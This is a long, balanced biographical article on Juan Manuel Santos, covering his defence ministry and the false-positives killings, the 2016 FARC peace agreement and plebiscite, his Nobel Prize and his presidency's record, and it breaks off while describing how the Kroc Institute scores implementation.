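# Juan Manuel Santos: President of Colombia, Nobel Peace Laureate and Chair of The Elders

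## What did Santos do before he became president?

Juan Manuel Santos, born in Bogotá on 10 August 1951, was a naval cadet, a coffee growers' representative, a newspaperman and three times a minister before he became president of Colombia. In his last ministry, defence, he dealt some of the heaviest losses suffered by the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army that had fought the state since 1964. In the same years, soldiers under his ministry were murdering civilians and reporting them as dead guerrillas. He was president from 2010 to 2018 and won the 2016 Nobel Peace Prize for the peace agreement his government negotiated with the FARC that year. Since November 2024 he has chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007.

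### The war and the family

The state was fighting two left-wing guerrilla armies, the FARC and the smaller National Liberation Army (ELN). By the mid-1980s right-wing paramilitaries had joined the war on the state's side, often with the cooperation or quiet consent of its forces. Philip Alston, who visited Colombia as the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, gave this outline in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). He wrote that guerrillas and paramilitaries both killed, kidnapped, seized land and took part in the drug trade, and that traffickers terrorised civilians to control land and bribed officials.

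By 1 July 2026, Colombia's official register listed 10,303,346 victims, about 19% of the population, according to the *Boletín Julio* (2026) of the Unidad para las Víctimas, the government's victims agency. The register includes people harmed in the conflict since 1985, so the total shows the war's reach rather than its death toll.

Santos's great-uncle Eduardo Santos was president of Colombia from 1938 to 1942. His grandfather, father and uncle were journalists at El Tiempo, the country's main newspaper, in which the family held a majority of the shares from 1913 to 2007. His cousin Francisco Santos was vice-president from 2002 to 2010, and the two served in the same government for three years.

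### Education and journalism

Santos left school in 1967 for the naval academy in Cartagena and was still a cadet when he left the navy in 1971. He then studied economics and business at the University of Kansas, graduating in 1973. He went on to London to represent Colombia's coffee growers at the International Coffee Organization, where producing and consuming countries negotiate over the trade. According to the Nobel Prize's *Juan Manuel Santos*, the biography published with his award, he did that work for about a decade. He also attended the London School of Economics while in London. In 1981 he earned a master's in public administration from Harvard and held a visiting fellowship at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy.

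Accounts of Santos's life usually include a London master's degree in economic development, dated 1975, which is harder to confirm than his other degrees. The Nobel biography gives no degree dates, and Columbia SIPA's profile *Juan Manuel Santos* names his Kansas and Harvard degrees but mentions London only under postgraduate studies.

Back in Bogotá he became deputy director of El Tiempo and wrote a column. His journalism there won the King of Spain prize, and in 1988 he held a Nieman fellowship, which brings working journalists to Harvard for a year. At 40 he left the paper for politics.

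### Trade, a foundation and a meeting with Mandela

President César Gaviria appointed Santos as Colombia's first minister of foreign trade in November 1991. The new ministry's job was to open a protected economy. Santos negotiated trade agreements with several Latin American countries and began building ties with Asia. In 1992 he also became president of the eighth United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD VIII). During his last year as minister he was also the presidential designate, next in line if the president could not serve. He was the last to hold that title before the vice-presidency replaced it.

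In 1994, while out of office, Santos set up the Good Government Foundation to promote better public administration. It followed the Third Way, a philosophy he took from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, which favours markets wherever they work and the state wherever equality, security or justice need it. The foundation also proposed a demilitarised zone and peace talks with the FARC, well before Santos had any power to pursue negotiations or became known as a hawk.

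Santos traces his commitment to peace to a 1996 meeting with Nelson Mandela. In his Nelson Mandela Annual Lecture, published by The Elders as *From South Africa to Colombia*, he said he had gone to South Africa to hand over the UNCTAD chairmanship and expected a short formality, but Mandela kept him for nearly three hours. Santos had watched the hearings of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission on television that morning, and the two men talked about victims and perpetrators speaking before the nation. According to Santos, Mandela's parting remark was that "without peace, Colombia will never take off". Santos is the only witness to the meeting cited here, and he gave this account in November 2026, thirty years later and as chair of the organisation Mandela founded. The foundation's proposal for talks does at least show that he was thinking along these lines in the 1990s.

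In August 2000 President Andrés Pastrana made Santos finance minister. Colombia was coming out of one of its worst economic crises in 70 years, and his task was to repair the public finances. That October Congress passed Law 617, which capped what departments and municipalities could spend on running costs. In 2001 it amended the constitution so that central government transfers to them no longer rose automatically with national revenue. Santos left the ministry when Pastrana's term ended in August 2002.

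### Minister of defence

The next president, Álvaro Uribe, had no interest in a demilitarised zone. His Democratic Security Policy of 2003 treated terrorism as the central threat to the country and aimed to defeat the FARC and the ELN, retake their territory, end the drug trade and demobilise the paramilitaries. His government's official position was that the state was fighting terrorists and that Colombia had no armed conflict. Santos, until then a Liberal, co-founded a party in 2005 to support Uribe, who later became his fiercest opponent. After being re-elected, Uribe appointed Santos defence minister in July 2006.

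Santos intensified the campaign. A revised policy in 2007 was meant to improve coordination between the security services and establish a permanent state presence in remote areas. The results that made him famous came in 2008.

On 1 March 2008 Colombian aircraft bombed a FARC camp just inside Ecuador, and troops then crossed the border. The raid, Operation Phoenix, killed Raúl Reyes, a member of the secretariat that ran the FARC. Colombia had not asked Ecuador's permission, and Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations.

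In Operation Jaque, on 2 July, soldiers posing as a humanitarian mission persuaded guerrillas to load fifteen hostages onto a helicopter, supposedly to move them to another camp, and flew them to freedom without firing a shot. The hostages included three Americans and Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC had held since 2002. Uribe later admitted that one of the rescuers had worn the Red Cross emblem, which the laws of war forbid as a disguise.

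Both operations were serious blows to the FARC, and Colombians widely saw them as turning points. The Nobel biography, an excerpt from an admiring book, describes Santos at this time as "always guided by the respect of International Humanitarian Law". The use of the emblem alone makes that description too generous, and there was a more serious problem.

### The false positives

Colombians use the term "false positives" for civilians whom soldiers killed and then reported as guerrillas killed in combat. In the usual case Alston described, a paid recruiter promised the victim a job somewhere remote. Soldiers killed him there, often within hours or days, then put a weapon in his hands or combat boots on his feet and reported a combat kill. Many victims were buried without being identified while their families searched for them. Relatives who went to the authorities or the press were often threatened.

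Soldiers did this because they were rewarded for kills. Commanders were under pressure to show progress, which they measured by body count, and Alston found an informal system of incentives for soldiers alongside a formal one for civilian informers. Two of the written rules predate Santos's time as minister. One is Directive 029, which the ministry secretly issued on 17 November 2005 under his predecessor, Camilo Ospina. According to Colombia Reports, it authorised payment "in cash or in kind" for information useful to military operations. The news agency IPS reported that it also covered rewards for capturing or killing leaders of armed groups, and that Ospina defended it as a way to regulate payments to civilians and make soldiers' incentives transparent. The other is Decree 1400 of May 2006, which critics fault on the same grounds.

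Human rights activists link the directive to the killings that followed. The Attorney General's human rights unit had reports of 73 extrajudicial killings in 2005, 122 in 2006 and 245 in 2007. The timing only partly supports this link, because Alston dated the spread of the practice to 2004, a year before the directive. The rewards included commendations as well as money. In June 2026 a retired general who had led the army's Seventh Brigade confirmed that he had handed out a hundred commendations for irregular kills, Semana reported in *Falsos positivos* (2026).

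#### How many victims, and who answers for them

The count comes mainly from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), the court that the 2016 agreement created, and it has moved several times.

| Announced | Period | Victims | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2002–2008 | 6,402 | Provisional minimum |
| April 2026 | 1990–2016 | 7,837 | Longer period, more sources |
| November 2026 | 1990–2016 | 7,961 | Victims identified by name |
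| November 2026 | 2002–2008 | 2,702 | Deaths whose time, place and manner the judges have established |
| November 2026 | 2005–2008 | 2,077 | The part of the 2,702 that falls in the worst years |

According to Dorado Suaza (2026), in *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837*, the number rose in April because the court had widened the period and cross-checked more records, not because of new killings, and the court's president expected it to keep rising as soldiers confess to deaths nobody had investigated. The 2,702 figure is lower because it counts only deaths backed by a judicial finding. The worst year in that count is 2007, Santos's first full year as minister, with 856 dead.

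JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 army units on the Caribbean coast had reported as operational results between 2002 and 2008. It found that 604 of them, about three in four, were unlawful.

On 19 November 2026 the court named ten retired generals as bearing the greatest responsibility for the killings of 2005 to 2008. All ten had held senior posts, according to Radio Santa Fe in *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). The best known is Mario Montoya, who commanded the army while Santos was minister. The judges held that Montoya had entrenched a de facto policy of body counts and set up ways to cover up the crimes, Europa Press reported in *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). Montoya and two others had repeatedly refused to accept responsibility, so their cases go to the court's prosecutors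 and they could face up to 20 years in prison. The other seven can still admit their part and receive restorative penalties, such as community work and restrictions on their liberty.

The court has started to sentence lower-ranking soldiers. It gave twelve former members of the La Popa battalion eight years of restorative sanctions, according to the podcast *¿Qué otras órdenes emitió el Tribunal para la Paz?* (2026). That judgment became final in July 2026, as El Espectador reported in *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026). In November the court sentenced five more ex-soldiers in a case involving 35 victims in the town of Dabeiba, according to El Espectador's *JEP emite tercera sentencia* (2026).

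#### What Santos did, and when

The scandal broke in 2008 over a group of young men from Soacha, a poor city next to Bogotá. Recruiters had lured them with fake job offers, and soldiers had killed them about 635 kilometres away. Carlos Franco, a former guerrilla who ran the vice-president's human rights office, found that nine of the missing men were recorded as combat kills in the north-east within days of disappearing. General Carlos Arturo Suárez then led an internal army inquiry, and in October 2008 the government dismissed 27 officers, including three generals, for administrative failures and irregular reporting of casualties. Montoya resigned, and on 4 November Santos publicly acknowledged that soldiers had carried out extrajudicial executions.

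He gave his fullest account on 11 June 2021 before the Truth Commission, another body that the peace agreement created. He appeared voluntarily and spoke for almost two hours, mostly listing corrective measures, which Justice Info's *Colombia* (2021) details. His ministry put inspectors in every army division and assigned legal advisers to commanders planning operations. It wrote the military's first handbook of operational law and stopped measuring success by body counts, ranking demobilisations and arrests above kills. Luz Marina Gil, the first civilian to head the military justice system, moved hundreds of cases to the ordinary courts.

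Santos said he had dismissed the first reports as rumour because he could not conceive of such a thing. Credible reports reached him in early 2007, when he said he took his first measures. He said he grasped the full scale only in mid-2008, when the UN brought him a soldier whose 67-year-old father had been murdered and passed off as a rebel. He called the pressure for body counts the "original sin" behind the killings. Cobb (2021) reported for Reuters that Santos said Uribe had backed this pressure. But Santos also said that Uribe never blocked the change of doctrine. At the end he asked the victims' mothers for forgiveness, saying, "This should never have happened."

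#### Does he bear responsibility?

Some victims' families think Santos should stand trial. Luz Marina Bernal, whose son was one of the Soacha dead, asked how a practice that people had denounced since the 1980s, and that courts had ruled on, could still be "rumours" to a defence minister in 2006. Silvia Serrano, a human rights lawyer at Georgetown University, made the same objection in legal terms. Public institutions had warned of faked combats as far back as the 1990s, and she argued that a minister who arrived to find soldiers under pressure to kill and rewarded for it should have known where that led. María Emma Wills, a researcher on the conflict, noted that Santos described his remedies at length in his testimony but said little about who had argued for counting bodies or who had checked the results.

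Santos told the commission that Juan Carlos Pinzón, a vice-minister at the time, had favoured denying all wrongdoing by the army. It is also awkward that Santos, as president, made him defence minister for four years.

Alston found no evidence that the killings were official policy or that senior officials had ordered them, which favours Santos. But he also found too many killings, across too many units, to blame on "bad apples", and failures at every stage of investigation and discipline, which reflect badly on Santos's ministry. Alston visited in June 2009, the month after Santos left office. UN News reported in *UN expert voices concern over murders committed by Colombian security forces* that Alston was expected to call for an end to all incentives for soldiers to kill, which suggests that the overhaul Santos described was not complete.

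Santos's best evidence is that cases fell by 92% between 2007 and 2009, on the court's figures. The dismissals, publicity and criminal cases came in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to his directives, but a minister intent on protecting the practice would hardly have issued them. He overstated the result in March 2010, when he said that the executions had stopped in October 2008 and that CINEP, a Colombian human rights centre, had confirmed it. CINEP replied that it had recorded seven more by the end of 2009.

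The timing of his response is harder for him to explain. By his own account, he had credible reports of the killings in early 2007, yet that became the deadliest year, and the mass dismissals came only in October 2008, after Soacha was in the news. This supports the charge that he acted too slowly on what he knew, though it doesn't show that he was behind the killings. He partly conceded the charge when he apologised for what happened while he was defence minister.

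Legally, he has so far been a possible witness. In spring 2026, after more than 300 petitions from victims and organisations, the court invited him and Uribe to testify voluntarily. Falah (2026) stressed in *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives* that the invitation was not an accusation.

The scandal did little to slow his career. He resigned in May 2009, saying he would run for president only if Uribe did not. After the Constitutional Court ruled out a third term for Uribe, Santos entered the race as his political heir and won in June 2010.

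## How did he reach a peace agreement with the FARC, and why did he win the Nobel Prize?

Santos ran in 2010 as the candidate who would continue Uribe's security policy. With Uribe's endorsement, he won about 69% of the second-round vote against Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá. Within months, his government was in secret contact with the FARC, and Uribe was becoming the leader of the opposition.

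### The break with Uribe

The war went on much as before, and in September 2010 the armed forces killed Mono Jojoy, the FARC's military commander. But Santos had said in his inaugural speech that the door to dialogue was not locked, and he soon reversed two of Uribe's positions.

The first concerned relations with Venezuela and Ecuador. During the 2000s the FARC lost about half its fighters and retreated from central Colombia to the borders with these two countries, whose governments were ideologically closer to it. *Conflict externalization and the quest for peace* (2020) recounts how that retreat and Colombia's hawkish response brought the three countries to the brink of war. Santos, whose defence ministry had bombed the FARC camp in Ecuador, repaired relations with both governments. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, later supported a negotiated end to the war.

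The second was the official line that Colombia had no armed conflict. A 2011 law recognised the conflict's victims and gave them rights to reparations and to the return of stolen land. In his speech *Transition in Colombia*, the government's peace commissioner, Sergio Jaramillo (2013), called this recognition the first step of the process. He argued that nobody can solve a problem "if things are not called by their proper name".

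Even Uribe's government had discreetly offered the FARC's new leader, Alfonso Cano, a "dignified" way out of the war after Operation Jaque. But Uribe wanted the guerrillas to cease hostilities before any negotiation, while Santos was willing to talk while they were still fighting.

### Secret contacts, 2010 to 2012

*Designing peace* (Nylander, Sandberg and Tvedt, 2018), an account by three diplomats who worked on the talks for Norway, dates the first contact to soon after Santos's inauguration in August 2010. The go-between was Henry Acosta, a Colombian who knew both the FARC and the governing elite. Envoys met near the Venezuelan border in early 2011, then three more times in Venezuela. The talks had no formal mediator, but the envoys chose Cuba and Norway as guarantors to help with logistics, build trust and step in when the parties got stuck.

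Arranging the FARC delegates' travel to Cuba took a long time. The parties eventually asked the Red Cross to organise the transport, which was a hard choice for the guerrillas after the army had misused the Red Cross emblem in Operation Jaque.

In November 2011 government forces killed Cano. The FARC stayed in the talks anyway, under a rule the two sides had adopted early on: "incidents on the ground shall not interfere with the talks".

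Exploratory talks began in Havana in February 2012, and Santos sent his brother Enrique, a journalist, as his personal envoy. The delegations lived within walking distance of each other and often met informally in the Norwegians' house. On 26 August, after ten rounds, they signed a General Agreement that set the agenda and rules. Uribe had already made the talks public, and ministers had denied them. Santos confirmed them on television on 4 September. Nylander and colleagues think the secrecy made an agenda possible, because Colombia's polarised politics would very likely have wrecked open talks.

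### The rules of the Havana talks

The agenda had five substantive points (land, political participation, ending the conflict, drugs and victims) and a sixth on putting the agreement into practice. It was deliberately narrow because the aim was to end the war, and Jaramillo said everything else belonged to "the political contest won with votes in a democracy". At the public launch in Oslo on 18 October 2012, the FARC's chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, attacked the economic model, foreign investment and military doctrine, none of which was up for discussion, but the agenda did not change.

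The parties then moved to Havana, away from the war and daily politics at home. This protected the negotiators but left many Colombians feeling shut out and added to suspicions of backroom deals. To reassure sceptics in the military and in business, Santos put a retired army general, a retired police general and a business leader on his delegation. Humberto de la Calle, a former vice-president, led it.

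Refusing a ceasefire was the hardest rule to defend. President Pastrana had given the FARC a demilitarised zone for talks between 1999 and 2002, and the guerrillas had used it to hold hostages, train fighters and plan operations. Jaramillo promised that this time "nothing will change in the field" until the parties signed. In his Nobel lecture, *Peace in Colombia*, Santos (2016) said he had learned from Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, that it is sometimes necessary to fight and talk at once. Without a ceasefire, people kept dying, and both sides were trying to motivate their troops while making the case for peace.

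Another rule was that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Either side could therefore make concessions on land reform without being bound by them if the talks later failed over justice. The parties reached partial accords on land in May 2013, political participation that November, and drugs on 16 May 2014.

### The 2014 election

Nine days after the drugs accord, Colombians voted in the first round of a presidential election that had become a contest over the peace talks in Havana. Óscar Iván Zuluaga, Uribe's candidate, had threatened to suspend the talks unless the FARC stopped its attacks. He came first with 29.25% to Santos's 25.69%.

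Before the second round, Zuluaga softened his position and offered to continue the talks on stricter conditions. Much of the left backed Santos to save the talks, although it disliked his economic policies. Santos won on 15 June with 50.95%, against about 45% for Zuluaga. The win let him keep negotiating, but many voters had chosen a candidate who distrusted the process, two years before there was an agreement to vote on.

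### Victims, justice and the ceasefire

The parties left the hardest subjects until late. When they turned to victims' rights, they invited victims to Havana in five delegations of twelve. The United Nations, Colombia's National University and the Catholic bishops organised the visits and included people harmed by every side. According to Nylander and colleagues, these meetings changed how the negotiators dealt with each other, and when the talks were later close to collapse, the victims defended them in public. The FARC also apologised to some communities, including Bojayá, where in 2002 one of its mortars hit a church and killed nearly eighty people sheltering inside.

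Disagreement over justice almost halted the talks. In July 2015 Santos asked for a separate commission of six legal experts, three chosen by each side. The commission drafted the plan for the Special Jurisdiction for Peace. The two sides announced their agreement on this court in September and completed the chapter on victims in December.

The FARC declared an open-ended unilateral ceasefire on 20 December 2014, suspended it in May 2015 and renewed it in July. *The Aftermath of Peace* (2025) cites the Conflict Analysis Resource Center's estimate that FARC offensive activity fell by 98% after the declaration. The government responded by halting air raids on FARC positions. Serving officers and guerrilla commanders worked out the terms of a bilateral ceasefire together, and the officers received much criticism at home for doing so. The parties signed it on 23 June 2016, and it took effect in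 August. On 26 September, Santos and the FARC's leader, Rodrigo Londoño, signed the full agreement in Cartagena.

### What the parties agreed

The revised text, the Government of Colombia and FARC-EP's *Final Agreement to End the Armed Conflict* (2016), has six chapters. (The initials EP stand for "People's Army", part of the FARC's full name.)

1. Rural reform: the state sets up a fund to distribute 3 million hectares free to farmers with little or no land over twelve years, and formalises title to another 7 million.
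2. Political participation: the state protects people who take part in politics, and areas hit hard by the war get 16 seats in Congress.
3. End of the conflict: the FARC disarms under UN supervision and becomes a legal party, with at least five seats in each house of Congress for two terms. The state pursues the groups that succeeded the paramilitaries.
4. Drugs: the state helps farmers replace illegal crops and treats drug use as a matter of public health, while the FARC cuts its ties to the trade.
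5. Victims: a truth commission, a unit to search for the missing, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace and a programme of reparations.
6. Implementation: a joint commission monitors compliance, with international verification and technical help from the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame.

#### How the court sets a sentence

An amnesty can cover a FARC commander's rebellion against the state, but not the gravest crimes. If he is accused of ordering kidnappings, judges cannot convict him on rank alone. They must find that he had effective control over the kidnappers, had information about the crime, and had the means to prevent or respond to it.

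The accused first appears before a panel that hears confessions. If he tells the full truth, the panel sends his case to a chamber of the court, which checks that the crimes match what he has admitted. The chamber then sentences him to between five and eight years of restricted liberty instead of prison. The judges decide where he lives, confine him to a small area and require him to ask permission to travel outside it. He also does work that repairs some of the harm, such as clearing mines or building schools. He can propose the project himself, but the panel has to approve it, and victims who live in the area must be able to give their views.

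A defendant who stays silent before the panel but confesses at trial, before the judgment, gets five to eight years in prison. One who never confesses and is convicted gets 15 to 20. These maximums cover all of a defendant's crimes, so someone responsible for a hundred kidnappings faces the same maximum as someone responsible for one. People who took part in grave crimes but did not play a decisive role can receive two to five years if they confess.

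The same scale applies to soldiers, including the generals accused over the false positives. Jaramillo defended this kind of bargain in 2013, before the court existed. He said anyone who thought Colombia could investigate fifty years of crimes case by case was "frankly lying to themselves", and that the attempt would end in de facto impunity. Many Colombians judged impunity by how long perpetrators spent in prison, but Jaramillo wanted people to judge it by how far victims obtained truth, justice and reparation.

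### The plebiscite

Polls before the vote put Yes at between 55% and 66%, according to the Wilson Center. On 2 October 2016, No won by 50.2% to 49.8%. Americas Quarterly's *Six Reasons Colombia Said "No" to FARC Peace Deal* put the margin at 54,000 votes. Muñoz Fuerte's *Why oppose a peace agreement?* puts turnout below 38%, so fewer than one in five eligible Colombians voted No, and about the same share voted Yes.

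Uribe led the No campaign. According to Good Authority (2016), he mainly argued that the deal was too lenient on the rebels and that a tougher one was possible. Opponents objected, accurately, that commanders who confessed to atrocities would avoid prison and could sit in Congress. Their claim that land reform threatened private property was much weaker, because the agreement's land chapter relies on expropriation under existing law and with compensation. Religious conservatives attacked the agreement's gender provisions as a threat to the traditional family. Political Violence at Glance's *War Dynamics and the “NO” Vote in the Colombian Referendum* repeats analysts' criticism that the government was complacent and failed to explain the deal.

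#### Who voted which way?

Yes won in most of the regions where the FARC was present. In Bojayá, 96% voted Yes, according to Colombia Reports. Support tended to be higher where the FARC, rather than paramilitaries, had done most of the harm. Turnout was highest in Antioquia and Casanare, two strongholds of Uribe's party, but northern Antioquia, which was at risk of renewed violence, voted Yes.

These comparisons use municipal vote totals, which cannot show how the victims living in each municipality voted. A survey in *Peace Dividends* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It found that people in municipalities where the FARC had been active supported the agreement and its main parts, and were less keen than other Colombians to change it after the plebiscite. The evidence supports fairly well the popular claim that the people who had suffered most from the FARC wanted to forgive and more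 distant voters did not, though only as a tendency.

Hurricane Matthew may also have contributed to the narrow defeat by disrupting voting on the Caribbean coast, which leaned towards Yes. *Rejecting Peace?* (Nygård and Weintraub, 2016) lists the storm and high abstention among the causes. The margin was so small that the storm could have decided the result, but so could many other factors.

### The revision and the missing second vote

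Santos met opponents of the deal, collected their proposals and sent his negotiators back to Havana. On 24 November, less than eight weeks after the plebiscite, he and Londoño signed a revised text in Bogotá.

Several changes answered real complaints. The new text defined restricted liberty, including the size of the area in which a convicted person must stay. Foreign jurists could now only advise, instead of sitting as judges as originally planned. The Constitutional Court gained a limited power to review the new court's rulings. The FARC had to declare its assets so that they could be used for reparations, and a new sentence stated that nothing in the agreement affected the right to private property. Santos said in Oslo that the new agreement incorporated most of the proposals he had received. That may be true by number, but commanders who confessed in time would still avoid prison and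 could still hold office, the two terms to which the No campaign objected most.

This time Santos submitted the agreement to Congress. The Senate approved it by 75 votes to 0 on 29 November and the lower house by 130 to 0 the next day, after Uribe's party had walked out.

Skipping a second plebiscite left the agreement's legitimacy open to question, especially because Jaramillo had said in 2013 that "what we agree to with the Farc will always be conditional on that vote". After voters rejected the deal, a Congress elected before the text existed passed a revised version that kept the most contested terms. Voters never had a chance to say whether the changes were enough.

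In the preamble, the Government of Colombia and FARC-EP defend this by citing a Constitutional Court ruling, made before the vote, that the president would keep the power to negotiate "other peace agreements" if No won. They add that the General Agreement required some form of public endorsement, and that a vote in Congress was one of the accepted forms. They also argue that the changes were substantial enough to make this a new agreement. Another worry, not mentioned in the preamble, was practical. Thousands of armed guerrillas were waiting under a ceasefire, and another campaign would have prolonged the wait by months.

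This is a good legal defence, because the plebiscite had rejected one text and nothing in the ruling as quoted required a second vote on another. It is weaker politically, because Jaramillo had promised the public a veto and the government used its legal room to get around the result. It is harder to say how much damage this did. Nylander and colleagues describe the No vote as only the first sign of broad resistance in Colombia's institutions and society, especially over justice and political participation. Bypassing the voters gave the agreement's opponents a lasting grievance, but the resistance existed before Congress voted, and a narrow Yes in a second plebiscite would hardly have ended it.

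### The Nobel Prize

On 7 October, five days after voters rejected the peace deal, the Norwegian Nobel Committee (2016) gave Santos the Peace Prize for his "resolute efforts" to end a war that had killed at least 220,000 people and displaced close to six million. The Committee credited him with starting the negotiations, pushing them forward and making sure that Colombians could vote on a deal he knew was controversial. In its view, voters had rejected "a specific peace agreement", not peace itself, and Santos had brought the war significantly closer to a peaceful end despite the result.

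The Committee also meant the award to influence events. It warned of a real danger that the war would flare up again, and hoped the prize would give Santos the strength to finish the peace process. Santos said it did, and in his lecture he compared the prize to a tailwind that reached a drifting ship.

No FARC leader shared the prize, although the Committee had honoured both sides of a peace process before, with Nelson Mandela and F. W. de Klerk in 1993 and Yasser Arafat, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Rabin in 1994. Its announcement paid tribute to "all the parties" but named the FARC commander, Londoño, only when urging both sides to keep the ceasefire, and gave no reason for leaving him out. The Committee may have thought that honouring a guerrilla commander, days after voters had rejected the deal as too soft on guerrillas, would make the deal harder to rescue. In Oslo, Santos said the prize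 also belonged to the negotiators in Havana, and he praised the FARC's team, "my adversaries", for their will to make peace.

That choice of word was central to his lecture on 10 December. A former army commander, General Álvaro Valencia Tovar, had taught him to distinguish an enemy, whom one hates, from an adversary, whom one can fight and still recognise as human. Santos drew on this distinction to argue that making peace is much harder than waging war, and that a final victory by force, when nonviolent alternatives exist, is a defeat of the human spirit. He did not renounce his own part in the war, saying he had fought the armed groups effectively "when the roads to peace were closed". That oversimplifies, since his forces killed Cano while his envoys were already meeting the FARC. His lesson about fighting and talking at the same time describes what he did more accurately.

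He also offered the agreement as a model for other wars, citing a Kroc Institute finding that it was the most comprehensive of 34 peace agreements signed over three decades. The institute was well qualified to judge, though the agreement had also given it a role in verification. He called for a new global strategy on drugs, which had helped fund Colombia's war, arguing that the war on drugs "has not been won, and is not being won".

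## How is his presidency judged, and has the peace held?

Santos had twenty months left in office when he returned from Oslo with the Nobel Prize. Although he was one of the most honoured heads of state abroad, he was one of the least popular presidents Colombia had had, with approval near 22% at the end of his term. That rating reflected Colombians' judgment of his eight years in government as well as the peace agreement.

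### Poverty, growth and trade

The share of Colombians living in poverty fell from 37.2% in 2010 to 27% in 2018 by the official measure of the time. The statistics agency later adopted a stricter method that puts the 2018 figure at 34.7%, but poverty also fell by that measure. High oil prices helped. The economy grew by almost 7% in 2011, but growth slowed after oil prices collapsed in 2014 and was 1.4% in 2017. To replace the lost revenue, the government raised value-added tax from 16% to 19% at the start of 2017.

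Santos continued opening the economy, as he had begun to do as trade minister. A free-trade agreement with the United States took effect in 2012 and one with the European Union in 2013, and Colombia founded the Pacific Alliance with Chile, Mexico and Peru. In May 2018 he signed the agreement to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that sets standards for economic policy, and Colombia became a member in 2020. According to the OECD, Colombia made important labour and social reforms to join, but members still asked it to do more about informal work, law enforcement, collective bargaining and crimes against trade unionists.

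### Land, victims and forests

The 2011 law on victims and land restitution changed what the state admitted it owed people, but it has returned little of their land. By June 2026, the authorities had registered over 14.2 million hectares as dispossessed, and judges had ruled for the claimants on 1.1 million, according to the Secretary-General's quarterly review (United Nations, 2026). A favourable ruling doesn't by itself return the land, and in December 2025 the United Nations (2026) put the area restituted at about 500,000 hectares.

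Much of this delay comes from the law itself, which sends claims through the courts. In 2025 judges ordered the return of 152,093 hectares. At that pace, even if a third of the outstanding claims turned out to be invalid, judges would need more than fifty years to get through the rest.

Santos enlarged the Chiribiquete national park in the Amazon to 4.3 million hectares, bigger than Switzerland, and greatly extended marine reserves. Outside the parks, forests fared badly. Annual deforestation rose from about 124,000 hectares in 2015 to 220,000 in 2017. The FARC had restricted clearing in some of the forests it controlled, and when it left, ranchers and land speculators moved in faster than the state did.

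### Why did coca spread?

Cultivation of coca, the raw material of cocaine, rose from about 48,000 hectares in 2013 to about 171,000 in 2017, according to the UN drugs office. Santos's opponents blame his decision to stop spraying the crop from the air in 2015, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the herbicide glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Spraying may well have held cultivation down, but the increase began in 2014, before the spraying stopped.

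Another explanation fits the timing better. In May 2014 the negotiators in Havana announced that the state would help coca farmers switch crops, which gave people a reason to plant coca so they would qualify for the help. The economists Mounu Prem, Juan Vargas and Daniel Mejía found that after the announcement, cultivation grew more in municipalities where the land suited coca. The peso also lost much of its value when oil prices fell, which made a crop that traffickers sell for dollars more profitable. These causes could all have worked together, and nobody has a firm figure for the share of each. The announcement is the most awkward for Santos, because the incentive it created was a foreseeable flaw in his own peace policy.

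### Why was he so unpopular?

The peace agreement explains only part of Santos's unpopularity. In August 2013, with farmers blocking roads across the country, he said that "the so-called national agrarian strike" did not exist. His Gallup approval rating fell from 48% to 21% within weeks, three years before the plebiscite. He recovered enough to win in 2014 with the help of left-wing voters who disliked his economics and had little reason to keep supporting him once the talks were safe. Uribe's supporters thought he had betrayed the mandate they gave him in 2010. The tax rise, the slump and a corruption scandal then added to his unpopularity.

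Foreigners saw Santos as the president who had ended a fifty-year war with the FARC, and domestic concerns such as VAT did not affect them.

### The Odebrecht money

Odebrecht was a Brazilian construction company that bribed officials across Latin America. In a settlement with the US Justice Department in December 2016, it admitted to paying more than $11 million in bribes in Colombia.

On 14 March 2017 Santos acknowledged that his 2010 campaign had received illegal money from Odebrecht. He apologised and said he had only just learned of the payments and had not authorised them. His former campaign manager, Roberto Prieto, had said that Odebrecht paid about $400,000 for campaign posters. Prosecutors also alleged that the company paid around $1 million for opinion research to benefit Santos's 2014 campaign, which the campaign denied.

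The National Electoral Council could not punish the 2010 campaign because the time limit for sanctions had run out. A court sentenced Prieto to five years in 2019, after he accepted charges that included influence-peddling and illicit enrichment. No court or electoral authority has found Santos personally responsible, but that is weaker than an acquittal because the council never ruled on the 2010 payments. Santos's claim that he did not know about a bill for posters is plausible, but it rests mostly on his word and Prieto's.

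Prosecutors later charged Óscar Iván Zuluaga, the candidate Santos beat in 2014, over Odebrecht money in Zuluaga's own campaign, so the scandal did not clearly benefit Santos's opponents either.

### The agreement after ten years

More than 13,600 FARC members laid down their arms, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años con un 36%* (2026), and in 2017 Colombia had its lowest murder rate in over three decades. UN observers collected 8,994 weapons, fewer than the number of members because that count included militia members and prisoners.

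Most of the former FARC fighters have stayed out of the war. By the United Nations count, over 11,000 are still going through reintegration, and they have set up more than 300 cooperatives. Their political party held ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms, but it won none in March 2026, when it had to win seats with votes (United Nations, 2026).

Disarming has also been dangerous for former combatants. The United Nations had confirmed 493 killings by late June 2026. The Ombudsperson, the state's human rights defender, counts 521, or about one in 26 of those who disarmed. The UN had confirmed five killings in 2026 by June, but MercoPress gives thirteen by September, and attempted killings rose from five in 2025 to fifteen. Prosecutors have obtained 109 convictions for attacks on former combatants, only five of them against people who instigated the attacks.

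#### How much has the state carried out?

The Kroc Institute, which monitors the agreement, divides it into 578 separate commitments. Its researchers collect official reports, press coverage and interviews and give each commitment a score, which the Colombian organisation Sur sets out:

- 0: nobody has started
- 1: minimal action, such as a first step
- 2: intermediate progress
- 3: complete

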